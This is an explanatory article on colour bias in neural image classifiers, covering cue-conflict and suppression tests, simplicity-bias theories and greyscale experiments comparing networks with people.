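# Colour bias in image classifiers: how it compares with shape and size, and how explanation methods measure it

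## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on colour?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "lemon" or "duck", to a picture. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A cue is a property of a picture that can be used to predict the label. For a lemon, the cues include its yellow colour, oval shape, finely pitted surface and egg-like size. A classifier that labels lemons correctly may depend on one of these cues or several, and its accuracy on ordinary lemons does not show which. The difference matters when the lemon is green or the photograph is black and white.

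### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. The red, green and blue values form three grids, called the RGB channels. In the usual format each number runs from 0 to 255, so pure red is (255, 0, 0) and pure blue is (0, 0, 255). A classifier given a picture 224 pixels on a side, a common size for these networks, therefore receives only a list of 150,528 numbers.

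A convolutional neural network processes the pixel values in layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. A filter with positive weights on the red channel and negative weights on the blue one gives large totals wherever the image is red. If the weights are positive on the left, negative on the right and equal across the channels, the filter responds to vertical edges of any colour. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's totals, so the numbers in the late layers (the network's activations) depend on large parts of the image. Vision transformers, the other main design, cut the image into patches and combine information between them, but their late activations also depend on large parts of the image.

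The last layer computes a score for every class. If $h$ is the final list of activations, the score of class $k$ is a weighted sum, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where each class has its own weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability.

The weights start out random. During training, an optimisation procedure compares the output for each image with the correct label and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that label more probable. The procedure optimises only for correct labels and does not specify which property of the image should produce them.

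### Colour, shape, texture and size

Colour has three components, which are hue, saturation and lightness. Hue separates red from yellow or blue, and people usually picture it as a position on a colour wheel. Saturation is the distance from grey, and lightness is the position between black and white. The RGB channels mix all three. Equal values in the three channels give a grey with no hue, and raising them together makes the grey lighter.

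The other cues have workable definitions, but the boundaries between them are not sharp. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, defines shape as the information in contours and spatial arrangement, including both the outline of the whole object and the form of its parts. It defines texture as repeated pattern and fine surface detail, and colour as chromatic information that is independent of layout and texture. They acknowledge that these features are continuous and depend on one another, so no change to an image removes one of them cleanly. A zebra's stripes, for example, are a texture, but each stripe also has edges and therefore a small shape. An object's size in an image is the number of pixels it covers, which depends on the distance of the camera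 as well as on the object.

### Red circles and blue squares

Suppose a training set contains only red circles, labelled A, and blue squares, labelled B. Let $c$ measure colour, as the red value minus the blue value divided by 255, so that $c = 1$ for red and $c = -1$ for blue. Let $s$ measure shape, with $s = 1$ for a circle and $s = -1$ for a square. A very simple classifier could compute

$$d = w_c\,c + w_s\,s,$$

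where $d$ is the score of class A minus the score of class B, and answer A whenever $d$ is positive.

In the training set colour and shape always match, so $c = s$ and $d = (w_c + w_s)\,s$. Every pair of weights with a positive sum therefore gives perfect training accuracy. For example, a classifier with $w_c = 3$ and $w_s = 0$ depends on colour alone, and one with $w_c = 0$ and $w_s = 3$ depends on shape alone. On every training image, these two classifiers produce the same score and therefore the same label.

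Given a blue circle, the colour classifier computes $d = -3$ and answers B, while the shape classifier computes $d = 3$ and answers A. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) prove the general version for deep neural networks (DNNs) before running controlled tests of which cue a network picks up. Every network that always follows colour fits a training set of this kind, and so does every network that always follows shape. No network can do both, because it would have to give the blue circle two labels.

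Which answer is right depends on what the labels were for. If the person who collected the images wanted to sort shapes, colour is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training images but may not in others. Scimeca and colleagues give the example of ducks, which a network may recognise by the water around them. If the aim was to sort paint samples by colour, shape is the shortcut. Burgert and colleagues point out that some tasks in dermatology and in the study of tissue under the microscope require interpreting colour, so colour is not always a shortcut in practice.

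*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that choose between algorithms, gives a stricter definition. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the target beyond what the core part provides during training, but adds none once the predictor is in use. Colour in the red-circle set would not qualify, because it adds no information once the shape is known. It would qualify if some of the training shapes were too blurred to make out, because colour would then indicate the label for those images. A classifier that has come to depend on colour would have the same trouble with a blue circle in either case.

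The blue circle is also an out-of-distribution image, meaning that it comes from a source that differs systematically from the training images. A new red circle drawn in the same way as the earlier ones is not out-of-distribution, and both classifiers label it correctly. Developers often test a classifier on images set aside from its training collection. Such a test could not distinguish these two classifiers, however many images it used.

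### Missing colour and misleading colour

A classifier that relies on colour can go wrong when colour is missing, as in a greyscale image, or misleading, as with a yellow aubergine, whose colour suggests another class. The blue circle's colour is misleading if we want circles in class A. A grey circle has equal red and blue values, so $c = 0$ and colour is missing.

A third classifier, with $w_c = 2$ and $w_s = 1$, shows why the two cases come apart. It too has perfect training accuracy.

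| Classifier | Red circle | Grey circle | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only (3, 0) | 3, answers A | 0, a tie | −3, answers B |
| Shape only (0, 3) | 3, answers A | 3, answers A | 3, answers A |
| Mixed (2, 1) | 3, answers A | 1, answers A | −1, answers B |

When colour is missing, the mixed classifier loses two thirds of its score, but the remaining third, which comes from shape, still favours A. Its probability for A falls from 95 to 73 per cent, and the label stays the same. When colour is misleading, the two thirds count against A, so the probability falls to 27 per cent and the label changes. In general, a classifier of this form keeps its label without colour whenever $w_s$ is above zero, but it keeps its label under misleading colour only if $w_s$ is larger than $w_c$.

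The two cases correspond to two kinds of experiment. A suppression test removes or weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy remains, often as relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. In a conflict test, the cues point to different classes, and the experimenter records which one the classifier follows. On greyscale versions of the training set, the mixed classifier has a relative accuracy of 1, the same as the classifier that ignores colour, and only a conflict test distinguishes them. Burgert and colleagues prefer suppression tests because, in a conflict test, a classifier may follow a cue that is conspicuous in the altered image rather than the one it mostly depends on in natural images. The small example suggests that using only one of the tests is risky.

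The choice of alteration matters too, because converting an image to greyscale can turn differences in colour into differences in brightness. The conversion usually replaces the three channel values with a single weighted sum (0.299 red + 0.587 green + 0.114 blue), copied into all three channels. Pure red then becomes a grey of 76 and pure blue a grey of 29. A classifier that learned to answer A whenever the red channel exceeds 50 would still sort the greyscale set perfectly, by brightness. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to even out the spread of brightness within each image after the conversion.

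Another alteration, channel shuffle, swaps an image's colour channels. Burgert and colleagues count it as a way of suppressing colour, which is reasonable for a varied collection of photographs. In the red-circle set, however, swapping red with blue would turn every circle blue, which would give the classifier misleading colour instead of removing colour.

### Informative, decodable, relied on

People who say that a network "uses colour" may mean any of three things.

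Saying that a classifier relies on colour may mean that colour is informative in the data, so that someone who knew only an object's colour could guess its label better than chance. One can establish this from the images, without any network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built sets of artificial images in which they controlled how informative colour was. At a setting of 0.5, for example, half of the triangles were red and the other half took a colour at random. How informative a cue is does not determine how much a network will depend on it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network. It reports that deep networks do not use features in the statistically best way, and sometimes rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one.

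Saying that a classifier relies on colour may also mean that colour can be decoded from the network. To test this, researchers freeze the network, record its activations for many images and train a much simpler classifier, called a probe or decoder, to predict colour from them. Hermann and Lampinen used a single linear layer followed by softmax. They first applied it to untrained networks with random weights, using images that combined shapes, textures and colours independently. Colour was perfectly decodable from two standard convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and AlexNet (at its last convolutional layer). Neither had learned any classes yet, so there was no learned decision for colour to influence. They then trained networks to classify one property while the others varied at random. The irrelevant properties became harder to decode, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance.

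A network can thus contain decodable information that it does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation does not use, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats a probe as measuring whether information is available, not whether the network causally uses it. *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) gives an example from a network that identified faces. A late layer represented many features of facial shape and texture, but the final decision used only a few of them, and different ones for different people.

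The remaining meaning is that the decision depends on colour. This is reliance, which is how far a classifier's output depends on a cue, as measured by removing or changing that cue. The three meanings differ for the shape classifier with weights 0 and 3. Colour predicts its training labels perfectly, and anyone can read the colour from its activations, since $c$ is one of the two numbers that enter its last layer. But its reliance on colour is zero, because the weight on $c$ is zero and changing the colour cannot alter the score. A separate term, colour bias, means a classifier's tendency to follow colour when other cues would work equally well or indicate a different class. The colour classifier and the mixed one both have this bias.

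Real networks have millions of weights and no single $w_c$ to look up, so researchers have devised explanation methods. A heat map marks the pixels or regions that a method rates as important. Attribute-based explanations score named properties such as "brown" or "round". A counterfactual image is a copy in which one attribute differs and the rest stays the same as far as possible, so that one can compare the classifier's outputs for the two images.

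### The same ambiguity for a child

A child who hears a new word for a new object is in much the same position as a classifier trained on red circles, because the word could refer to any of the object's properties. In 1988, according to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children a small, blue, U-shaped wooden toy and called it a "dax". They then asked which of several other toys, which differed from it in size, material or shape, was a dax. Two- and three-year-olds and adults extended the word to objects of the same shape, but not to those that shared only the size or texture.

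Later versions of this experiment added colour to the properties set against shape. In *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, Yee, Jones and Smith (2012) offered children one object that matched the original in shape, one in colour and one in texture. They describe the preference for shape as growing stronger between 18 and 24 months of age. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, confirms the effect overall but finds that its size varies greatly between studies and that selective publication may have inflated it. In *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues describe shape as a child's first best guess about a new category, to which the child later adds other knowledge. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, adults were almost exactly as accurate on greyscale photographs as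 on the originals, so they can do without colour in many pictures.

Not every learner gives this answer. van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, taught "dax" as the name of a toy to a Border Collie that already knew the names of 43 objects. After ten minutes with the toy, the dog applied the word to objects of similar size. After 39 days, it tended to apply the word to objects of similar texture.

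## When colour, shape and size predict the label equally well, which does a network learn, and why?

When a network is trained to separate red circles from blue squares, a colour rule and a shape rule fit the data equally well, so something about the network or its training must determine which it learns. In the most direct experiment, Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all agreed with the label, and all three learned colour. In experiments with other pictures, networks also relied on colour more than on shape or size, though not more than on every other cue. The explanations for this are still incomplete.

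### The diagonal test

Scimeca and colleagues adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people switch between rules for sorting cards. Suppose each picture has one of three colours (red, green or blue), one of three shapes (square, ellipse or triangle) and one of three sizes (small, medium or large). The 27 combinations form a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. The training set uses only the three cells on the cube's diagonal, which are small red squares (label 1), medium green ellipses (label 2) and large blue triangles (label 3). Colour, shape or size alone is enough to get every label right.

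The off-diagonal cells then show which feature a classifier follows when the features conflict. A large red ellipse has colour 1, shape 2 and size 3, so an answer of 1 means the classifier followed colour, 2 means it followed shape, and 3 means it followed size.

A single picture proves little, so the researchers average over the whole cube. For $K$ cues with $L$ values each, the unbiased accuracy of a classifier $f$ for cue $k$ is

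$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K} \Pr\left[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k\right],$$

where $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is a picture with value $i_1$ for the first cue, $i_2$ for the second, and so on. This is the accuracy that the classifier would have if cue $k$ defined the correct label and every combination were equally common.

A classifier that follows only colour is right about colour in all 27 cells, so it scores 100 per cent. It is right about shape only where the shape number equals the colour number. Each of the three colours has one matching shape, which comes in three sizes, so there are nine such cells and the score is 9/27, or 33 per cent. The same count gives 9/27 for size. We should therefore expect a classifier that ignores shape to score 33 per cent for shape.

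Scores between 33 and 100 per cent are harder to interpret. A classifier that took a majority vote among the three cues, and picked one at random when all three disagreed, would label every diagonal picture correctly and score 17/27, or 63 per cent, for each cue.

### Results on simple shapes

The pictures came from dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, such as squares and ellipses, on a black background. It covers every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. Scimeca and colleagues added four colours (white, red, green and blue), for a total of 2,949,120 pictures, each 64 pixels on a side. Because there were only three shapes, they used three values of every other cue. Position varied at random and gave no information about the label. With four cues there are 81 combinations of values instead of 27, but a classifier that follows only colour still scores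 one third on each of the other cues.

They trained a feed-forward network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel, a 20-layer convolutional network called ResNet20, and a small vision transformer. They trained each network ten times from different random weights, and the results varied little between runs. Unbiased accuracy for colour was near 100 per cent in all three. In the feed-forward network and the transformer, unbiased accuracy for size, shape and orientation stayed at 33 per cent, the score of a network that follows only colour. ResNet20 also learned to use size somewhat, shape less and orientation least.

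The researchers then let colour vary at random, so that only size, shape and orientation predicted the label. The networks now relied most on size, followed by shape and then orientation. They could therefore learn size from these pictures, but had made little use of it when colour also predicted the label.

### Do the face results come from skin colour?

The same study includes a test on UTKFace, a set of 33,488 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. The gender labels have two values, so the researchers reduced each cue to two classes, which made chance accuracy 50 per cent. Ethnicity had the highest unbiased accuracy in all three designs, followed by gender and then age, but no cue dominated as colour had on dSprites. When ethnicity was not one of the agreeing cues, gender led.

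Scimeca and colleagues compare the networks' bias towards ethnicity in face images with their bias towards colour on dSprites, and conclude that the networks use skin colour. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it, because ethnicity labels also correlate with hair and facial features, and perhaps with how the photographs were taken. A test would have to change only the skin colour in each face, or repeat the training on grey faces of matched brightness, and the study does neither.

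The networks labelled the diagonal faces perfectly, but no single cue accounted for that accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used an additional cue that the collection does not label. The networks could equally have combined the three known cues, because a majority vote among three two-valued cues labels every diagonal face correctly but scores only 75 per cent for each cue. Whatever visual property lies behind the ranking, it still matters for fairness, because these networks learned ethnicity more readily than age when either would have predicted the label.

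### The smallest network that learns each cue

Scimeca and colleagues propose an explanation based on the complexity of each cue. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Similarly, the complexity of a cue is that of the simplest function that labels the pictures by that cue with few errors. No procedure can compute this quantity exactly, so as a stand-in the researchers built versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of channels and looked for the smallest one that could learn the cue with less than 1 per cent error on the training pictures.

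A network needed about 1,200 parameters (its adjustable weights and constants) to learn colour, about 4,600 to learn size and about 17,600 to learn shape. Even 273,000 parameters were too few to learn orientation.

These differences make sense given what each task involves. To tell red, green and blue objects apart on a black background, a network can add up each colour channel over the whole picture and pick the largest total, wherever the object lies. It can also use a total to judge size, but it must compare that total with two cut-off points and allow for the object's colour, because a white object fills three channels and a red one only one. Shape depends on how the lit pixels are arranged, and the network must give the same answer at every size, position and angle. Orientation is harder still, because a tilted square and a tilted ellipse have little in common.

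The second step of the argument connects complexity with probability. It uses an inequality from work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues in 2019:

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $p(f)$ is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function $f$, $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of that function's complexity, and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. Each extra unit of complexity divides the upper bound on $p(f)$ by $2^a$. If $a = 1$, adding ten units of complexity divides the bound by 1,024. Far more of the weight settings that fit the diagonal set should therefore compute a simple rule such as colour than a complex one, and training should usually end at one of these simple-rule settings.

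This tendency is known as simplicity bias. Theorists first used it to explain why large networks often do well on new images instead of just memorising the training images. Scimeca and colleagues point out that it becomes a disadvantage once the simple cue stops predicting the label.

The argument has gaps. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so a simple function can still be rare. It also describes randomly drawn weights, whereas a trained network reaches its weights through many small updates. And a parameter count is not a value of $\tilde K$, so putting 1,200 and 4,600 into the formula would not show how often colour should beat size. The argument therefore predicts only an order (colour, size, shape, orientation), which matches the order in ResNet20. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so a match would occur by chance about one time in 24. The match is suggestive evidence, but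 it comes from a single image dataset.

### Basins of attraction

Scimeca and colleagues therefore looked for more direct evidence that colour rules are abundant. A network's weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Some of the points that fit the diagonal set correspond to networks that classify by colour, and others to networks that classify by shape. Ordinary training almost never produces a network that classifies by shape, so the researchers made one by training ResNet20 on all the combinations with shape as the label.

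They then shifted the weights by some distance, trained the network again on the diagonal set for 50 passes, and checked which cue it followed. If it still follows shape after a large shift, the shape rule has a wide basin of attraction, meaning that training leads to it from a large region of starting points. They repeated the procedure for the other cues. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had followed another cue switched to colour as the shifts grew.

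| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank in the ResNet20 test | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | about 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | about 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | about 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The ranks agree at the top and bottom but not in the middle. Size needs about a quarter of the parameters that shape needs, and ResNet20 followed size more than shape, yet shape has the larger basin. Scimeca and colleagues say that the basins "largely" follow the order of preference, but do not explain this exception. It may arise because distances are hard to compare between networks, since the same shift disturbs a network with small weights more than one with large weights. The basins support the claim that colour rules are abundant and orientation rules scarce, but not the finer claim that complexity fixes the whole order.

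Another measurement agrees with the broad claim. The researchers found a curve of weight settings that runs from a colour-following network to an orientation-following one, with every setting on the curve fitting the diagonal set. The network followed colour along most of the curve and switched quickly to orientation near the end.

### Colour comes early in training

Colour rules are abundant, but that does not explain how training reaches one. Theorists have studied this by looking at how fast a network learns different cues. For very wide networks trained with a squared-error loss, they can split the gap between the outputs and the correct labels into independent components, each of which shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. Here $t$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is a number specific to the component. The values of $\lambda$ come from the neural tangent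 kernel (NTK), which describes how much a correction for one image changes the output for another. Suppose the colour component has a $\lambda$ ten times that of the shape component. When the colour component has shrunk to 1 per cent of its initial size, the shape component is still at 63 per cent of its own initial size.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) applied this analysis to sets of images in which most examples share a shortcut. In one set, 95 per cent of the cats but 5 per cent of the dogs were dark. They report that shortcuts predicted the labels less well than the intended cue, but aligned more closely with the fast components.

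Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked a network as it learned to sort handwritten digits in two colours. The network learned colour rapidly at the start, and the digits themselves became the dominant cue only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the bias towards colour. Training on smaller batches of images weakened it, so the preference depends partly on the training procedure.

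In coloured-digit sets of this kind, colour usually predicts the label imperfectly, and correcting the resulting errors pushes the network towards shape. A diagonal set has no examples where colour predicts the wrong label. With the usual loss, the push on the correct class's score has strength $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that class. Once colour alone has raised $p$ to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, so the network has very little pressure to learn shape.

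A different theory leads to the same expectation. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule $p$ costs

$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

bits, where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule itself, $N$ is the number of training images and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label needed to make up for the rule's errors. In one of their tests, colour indicated the correct class for 75 per cent of the digits and the shape of the digit always did. A colour rule then costs 0.81 extra bits per label, and a perfect shape rule costs none. If the shape rule took, say, 8,100 more bits to write down, colour would be the cheaper choice up to about 10,000 images and shape would be cheaper beyond that.

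Marty and colleagues estimated $L$ from how many examples a network needs to learn the cue on its own, which is closer to a description length than a parameter count is. They then trained small networks on sets of different sizes and recorded the size at which the networks switched from relying on one cue to relying on another. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks followed colour when trained on few images and the shape of the digit when trained on more.

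On the diagonal set, both cues predict the label perfectly, so $D$ is zero for both and only $L$ is left. The formula therefore favours the simpler rule at every value of $N$. If the theory is right, adding more red circles and blue squares would never make a network that follows colour switch to shape.

### Easy cues can beat better ones

Hermann and Lampinen found an advantage for colour a year before the diagonal test. Their pictures combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and seven of each appeared in training. In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these cues predicted the label perfectly. When the cues were colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, while shape was less decodable than before training in two of the layers.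 When the cues were shape and texture, shape was easier to decode. The cues therefore kept the same order after training. However, a network may not use a feature that can be decoded from it, so this is weaker evidence about its decisions than an off-diagonal test.

A second experiment did measure reliance, but its inputs were rows of 32 binary digits rather than pictures. Each row contained two cues. The network could read the easy cue with a weighted sum of the digits, but had to combine digits nonlinearly to read the hard one. It relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80 per cent of the time and the hard cue matched it 90 per cent of the time.

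*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* expresses this trade-off as a formula. Its artificial data contain two cues. Each cue $i$ has a strength $\mu_i$, which determines how well it predicts the label, and an amplification $a_i$, which determines how large a signal it contributes to the input. Amplification is one form of availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue. Under some simplifying approximations, the paper shows that the output of a wide two-layer network whose units replace negative totals with zero is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$.

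A cue that predicts the label 90 per cent of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that predicts it 80 per cent of the time has $\mu = 0.84$. The network therefore favours the less predictive cue once its amplification is more than about 1.5 times that of the other. If the two cues predict the label equally well, the network favours whichever is amplified more. In the accompanying experiments, the bias towards the more available cue grew with the number of layers.

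Theorists disagree about what a network needs in order to have such a bias. The same analysis proves that a purely linear network has none, but the proof assumes that examples of a class lie close together. Lim and colleagues drop that assumption and find that even a linear network gives extra weight to a shortcut that most of the training images share.

In images, a feature's availability can depend on its area. The 2023 work also trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, on images with a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class. When the two predicted the class equally well, the network followed the larger object, and it could do so even when the larger object was less reliable. Area may also help to explain the dSprites results, since every lit pixel shows the object's colour but only the pattern of its edges shows its shape. In another test, with birds on land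 and water backgrounds, removing the colour from the background made ResNet18 more accurate on birds shown against the wrong background.

### Position, texture and the choice of competitors

On dSprites, position varied at random, so the results cannot show how colour compares with it. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) included position. It used handwritten digits on grey backgrounds and controlled six properties: position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. In one study, two of the six agreed perfectly during training, as in a diagonal set with two cues, while the other four varied at random. The two properties no longer agreed in the test pictures.

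When hue predicted the label as well as shape or size did, ResNet18 learned hue almost exclusively. After training to name digits that each had their own hue, it had 0 per cent accuracy on digits in the wrong hue. With size in place of shape, its accuracy was 1 per cent. But the network relied on position over hue just as strongly, and it also relied on position over the other four properties.

Earlier training changed this order. Eulig and colleagues took a larger network, ResNet50, already trained on ImageNet photographs, and retrained only its last layer on the digits. This network followed hue rather than position when both predicted the label equally well. They suggest that ImageNet contains little information about where objects are, and that training on it therefore makes a network partly insensitive to position.

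Texture's rank varies even more between studies. It ranked last in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, and ResNet18 never used it as a shortcut in the digit pictures. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, which used four shapes and four textures. After training on pictures where texture strongly predicted the label, their small convolutional network followed texture on 88 per cent of the pictures where the two cues conflicted, and shape on 6 per cent. For a small transformer, the figures were 94 and 4 per cent. All these groups drew their textures differently, and a bold pattern is presumably easier to extract than a faint one.

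How cues rank therefore depends partly on the values chosen for each one. If the colours were three similar shades of green and the shapes were a circle, a star and a cross, a network might well learn shape rather than colour. Eulig and colleagues warn that they picked their values by intuition, so their results do not show which property is the stronger shortcut in general.

### How far the result reaches

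The dSprites objects are red, green, blue or white on a black background, which is about as easy to learn as colour can be. Each object has one flat colour, and nothing else in the picture has any. This surely helps colour, but it cannot be the whole reason for its lead. Hue also beat shape and size in the digit pictures, where each hue class covered a 30-degree band of the colour wheel and every digit mixed a lighter and a darker shade in a textured pattern.

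Perfect agreement between the cues seems to matter more. When Eulig and colleagues repeated the hue-and-shape test with exceptions in 5 per cent of the training pictures, ResNet18's accuracy on digits in the wrong hue rose from 0 to 98 per cent. But the exceptions had to involve the class being tested. In another version, one digit was always blue, while the other two each appeared in both red and green. The varied digits could have shown the network that hue was irrelevant, but they barely improved its accuracy on the first digit in a new hue. Eulig and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every school bus is yellow and other cars come in many colours. A network trained on it may still fail to recognise a red bus.

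Each complexity estimate is the size of the smallest ResNet20 that learned the cue, so a different network design might give different numbers. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, which saves parameters on some tasks but not on others. A small network may also fail to learn a cue because training does not find suitable weights, even though they exist. Marty and colleagues use a measure that avoids the parameter count, but they have tried it only on a simple network with two hidden layers and 32×32-pixel images.

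These results all come from small or medium-sized networks and mostly from artificial pictures. Nobody appears to have repeated the full dSprites comparison independently in 2025 or 2026. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) reuse the diagonal sets, but Scimeca had a leading part in that research, which aims to reduce shortcuts. The 2026 work supports the general mechanism, in which networks learn easy cues early and may keep relying on them, but it does not test colour against shape and size on equal terms.

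A conflict test can show that a network favours colour, but it also doesn't measure how much the network needs colour when the cues agree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this distinction for shape and texture. In ordinary photographs, colour rarely predicts the label as well as it does in a diagonal set. Lemons, bananas and taxis can all be yellow, and cars come in many colours. A network therefore cannot tell hundreds of kinds of object apart well by colour alone, however easy colour is to learn.

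## How much do classifiers trained on photographs depend on colour?

Classifiers trained on everyday photographs usually lose only a little accuracy on greyscale pictures. In the most detailed comparison so far, Burgert and colleagues found that twelve networks kept between 86 and 99 per cent of their accuracy on greyscale pictures of common objects. Colour matters more for telling bird species apart, and for most of the medical and satellite images that researchers have tested. Giving a picture the wrong colours also reduces accuracy more than removing its colour.

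### Shape, texture and then colour

In 2017 Samuel Ritter and colleagues adapted word-learning experiments from child psychology to test neural networks. They compared an image with two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour, and the networks tended to treat the shape match as more similar. This preference does not show how much accuracy a network would lose without colour.

Two years later Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared shape with texture instead. They used style transfer, which repaints one photograph in the surface patterns of another and can produce, for example, a cat with elephant skin. If a network assigns $n_s$ images to the shape's class and $n_t$ to the texture's class, its shape bias is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture's class, while people mostly chose the shape's.

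This score does not separate colour from texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that the repainted images copied colour along with texture. So a network that labelled a picture "elephant" because it was grey would have been counted as following texture.

In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) trained convolutional networks (CNNs) on six collections of ordinary colour photographs, including birds, flowers and pets. They then tested the networks on three versions of new photographs: one in the original colours, one in greyscale and one with the colour channels rearranged. The rearrangement moved the green values into the red channel, the blue values into the green and the red values into the blue, which turns a red strawberry blue.

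ResNet-18, a standard network, was most accurate on images in their original colours, less accurate on greyscale images and least accurate on images in the wrong colours. Other architectures behaved similarly, but the size of the loss varied a good deal between datasets. Greyscale reduced accuracy much more on birds than on pets. Networks pretrained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than networks trained from scratch. Singh and colleagues concluded that CNNs often rely heavily on colour.

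The lower accuracy on wrong colours suggests that colour can mislead these networks, as it misled the mixed classifier with weights 2 and 1. However, blue strawberries are not a clean conflict test, because blue may not point to any other class. They also differ more from the training images than grey strawberries do. On one of the collections, Singh and colleagues measured a statistical distance from the originals of 0.06 for greyscale images and 0.10 for images with switched channels. Some of the extra drop in accuracy may therefore come from unfamiliar images rather than misleading colours.

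### Six alterations

Burgert and colleagues compared colour with shape and texture by suppressing each in two ways. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a square grid and either shuffling the patches or rotating each one in place. They weakened texture by smoothing the image with either a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, or a bilateral filter, which gives more weight to neighbours of similar colour and so keeps edges sharper. They suppressed colour by converting the image to greyscale or shuffling its colour channels.

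The shape and texture alterations were checked on 800 images, with texture measured by fine detail and shape by edges. The bilateral filter preserved 52 per cent of the texture measure and 80 per cent of the shape measure, while Gaussian blur preserved 35 and 66 per cent. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid preserved all of the texture measure but only 18 per cent of the shape measure. None of the measures uses colour, so the check does not cover greyscale or channel shuffle.

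### Twenty people and twelve networks

For the main test, the researchers took 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, bird, knife and aeroplane. Twenty people each saw every photograph in one version: original, greyscale, smoothed, or with its patches shuffled on a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid. The 3 × 3 grid mainly breaks up an object's overall outline, and the 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then chose one of the 16 category names or "not clear".

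The networks received the same pictures. ImageNet has many narrow classes, such as individual breeds of dog, so the researchers added up each network's probabilities for the classes in each category. They counted an answer as correct if the total for the right category was above 0.5. The table gives relative accuracy for people and for eight of the twelve networks.

| | Greyscale | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
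|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.763 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.924 | 0.795 | 0.832 | 0.276 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.948 | 0.867 | 0.943 | 0.618 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.859 | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.217 |
| ConvMixer | 0.891 | 0.815 | 0.920 | 0.437 |
| EfficientNet | 0.987 | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.240 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.969 | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.647 |
| Vision transformer | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.930 | 0.636 |
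| CLIP | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.758 |

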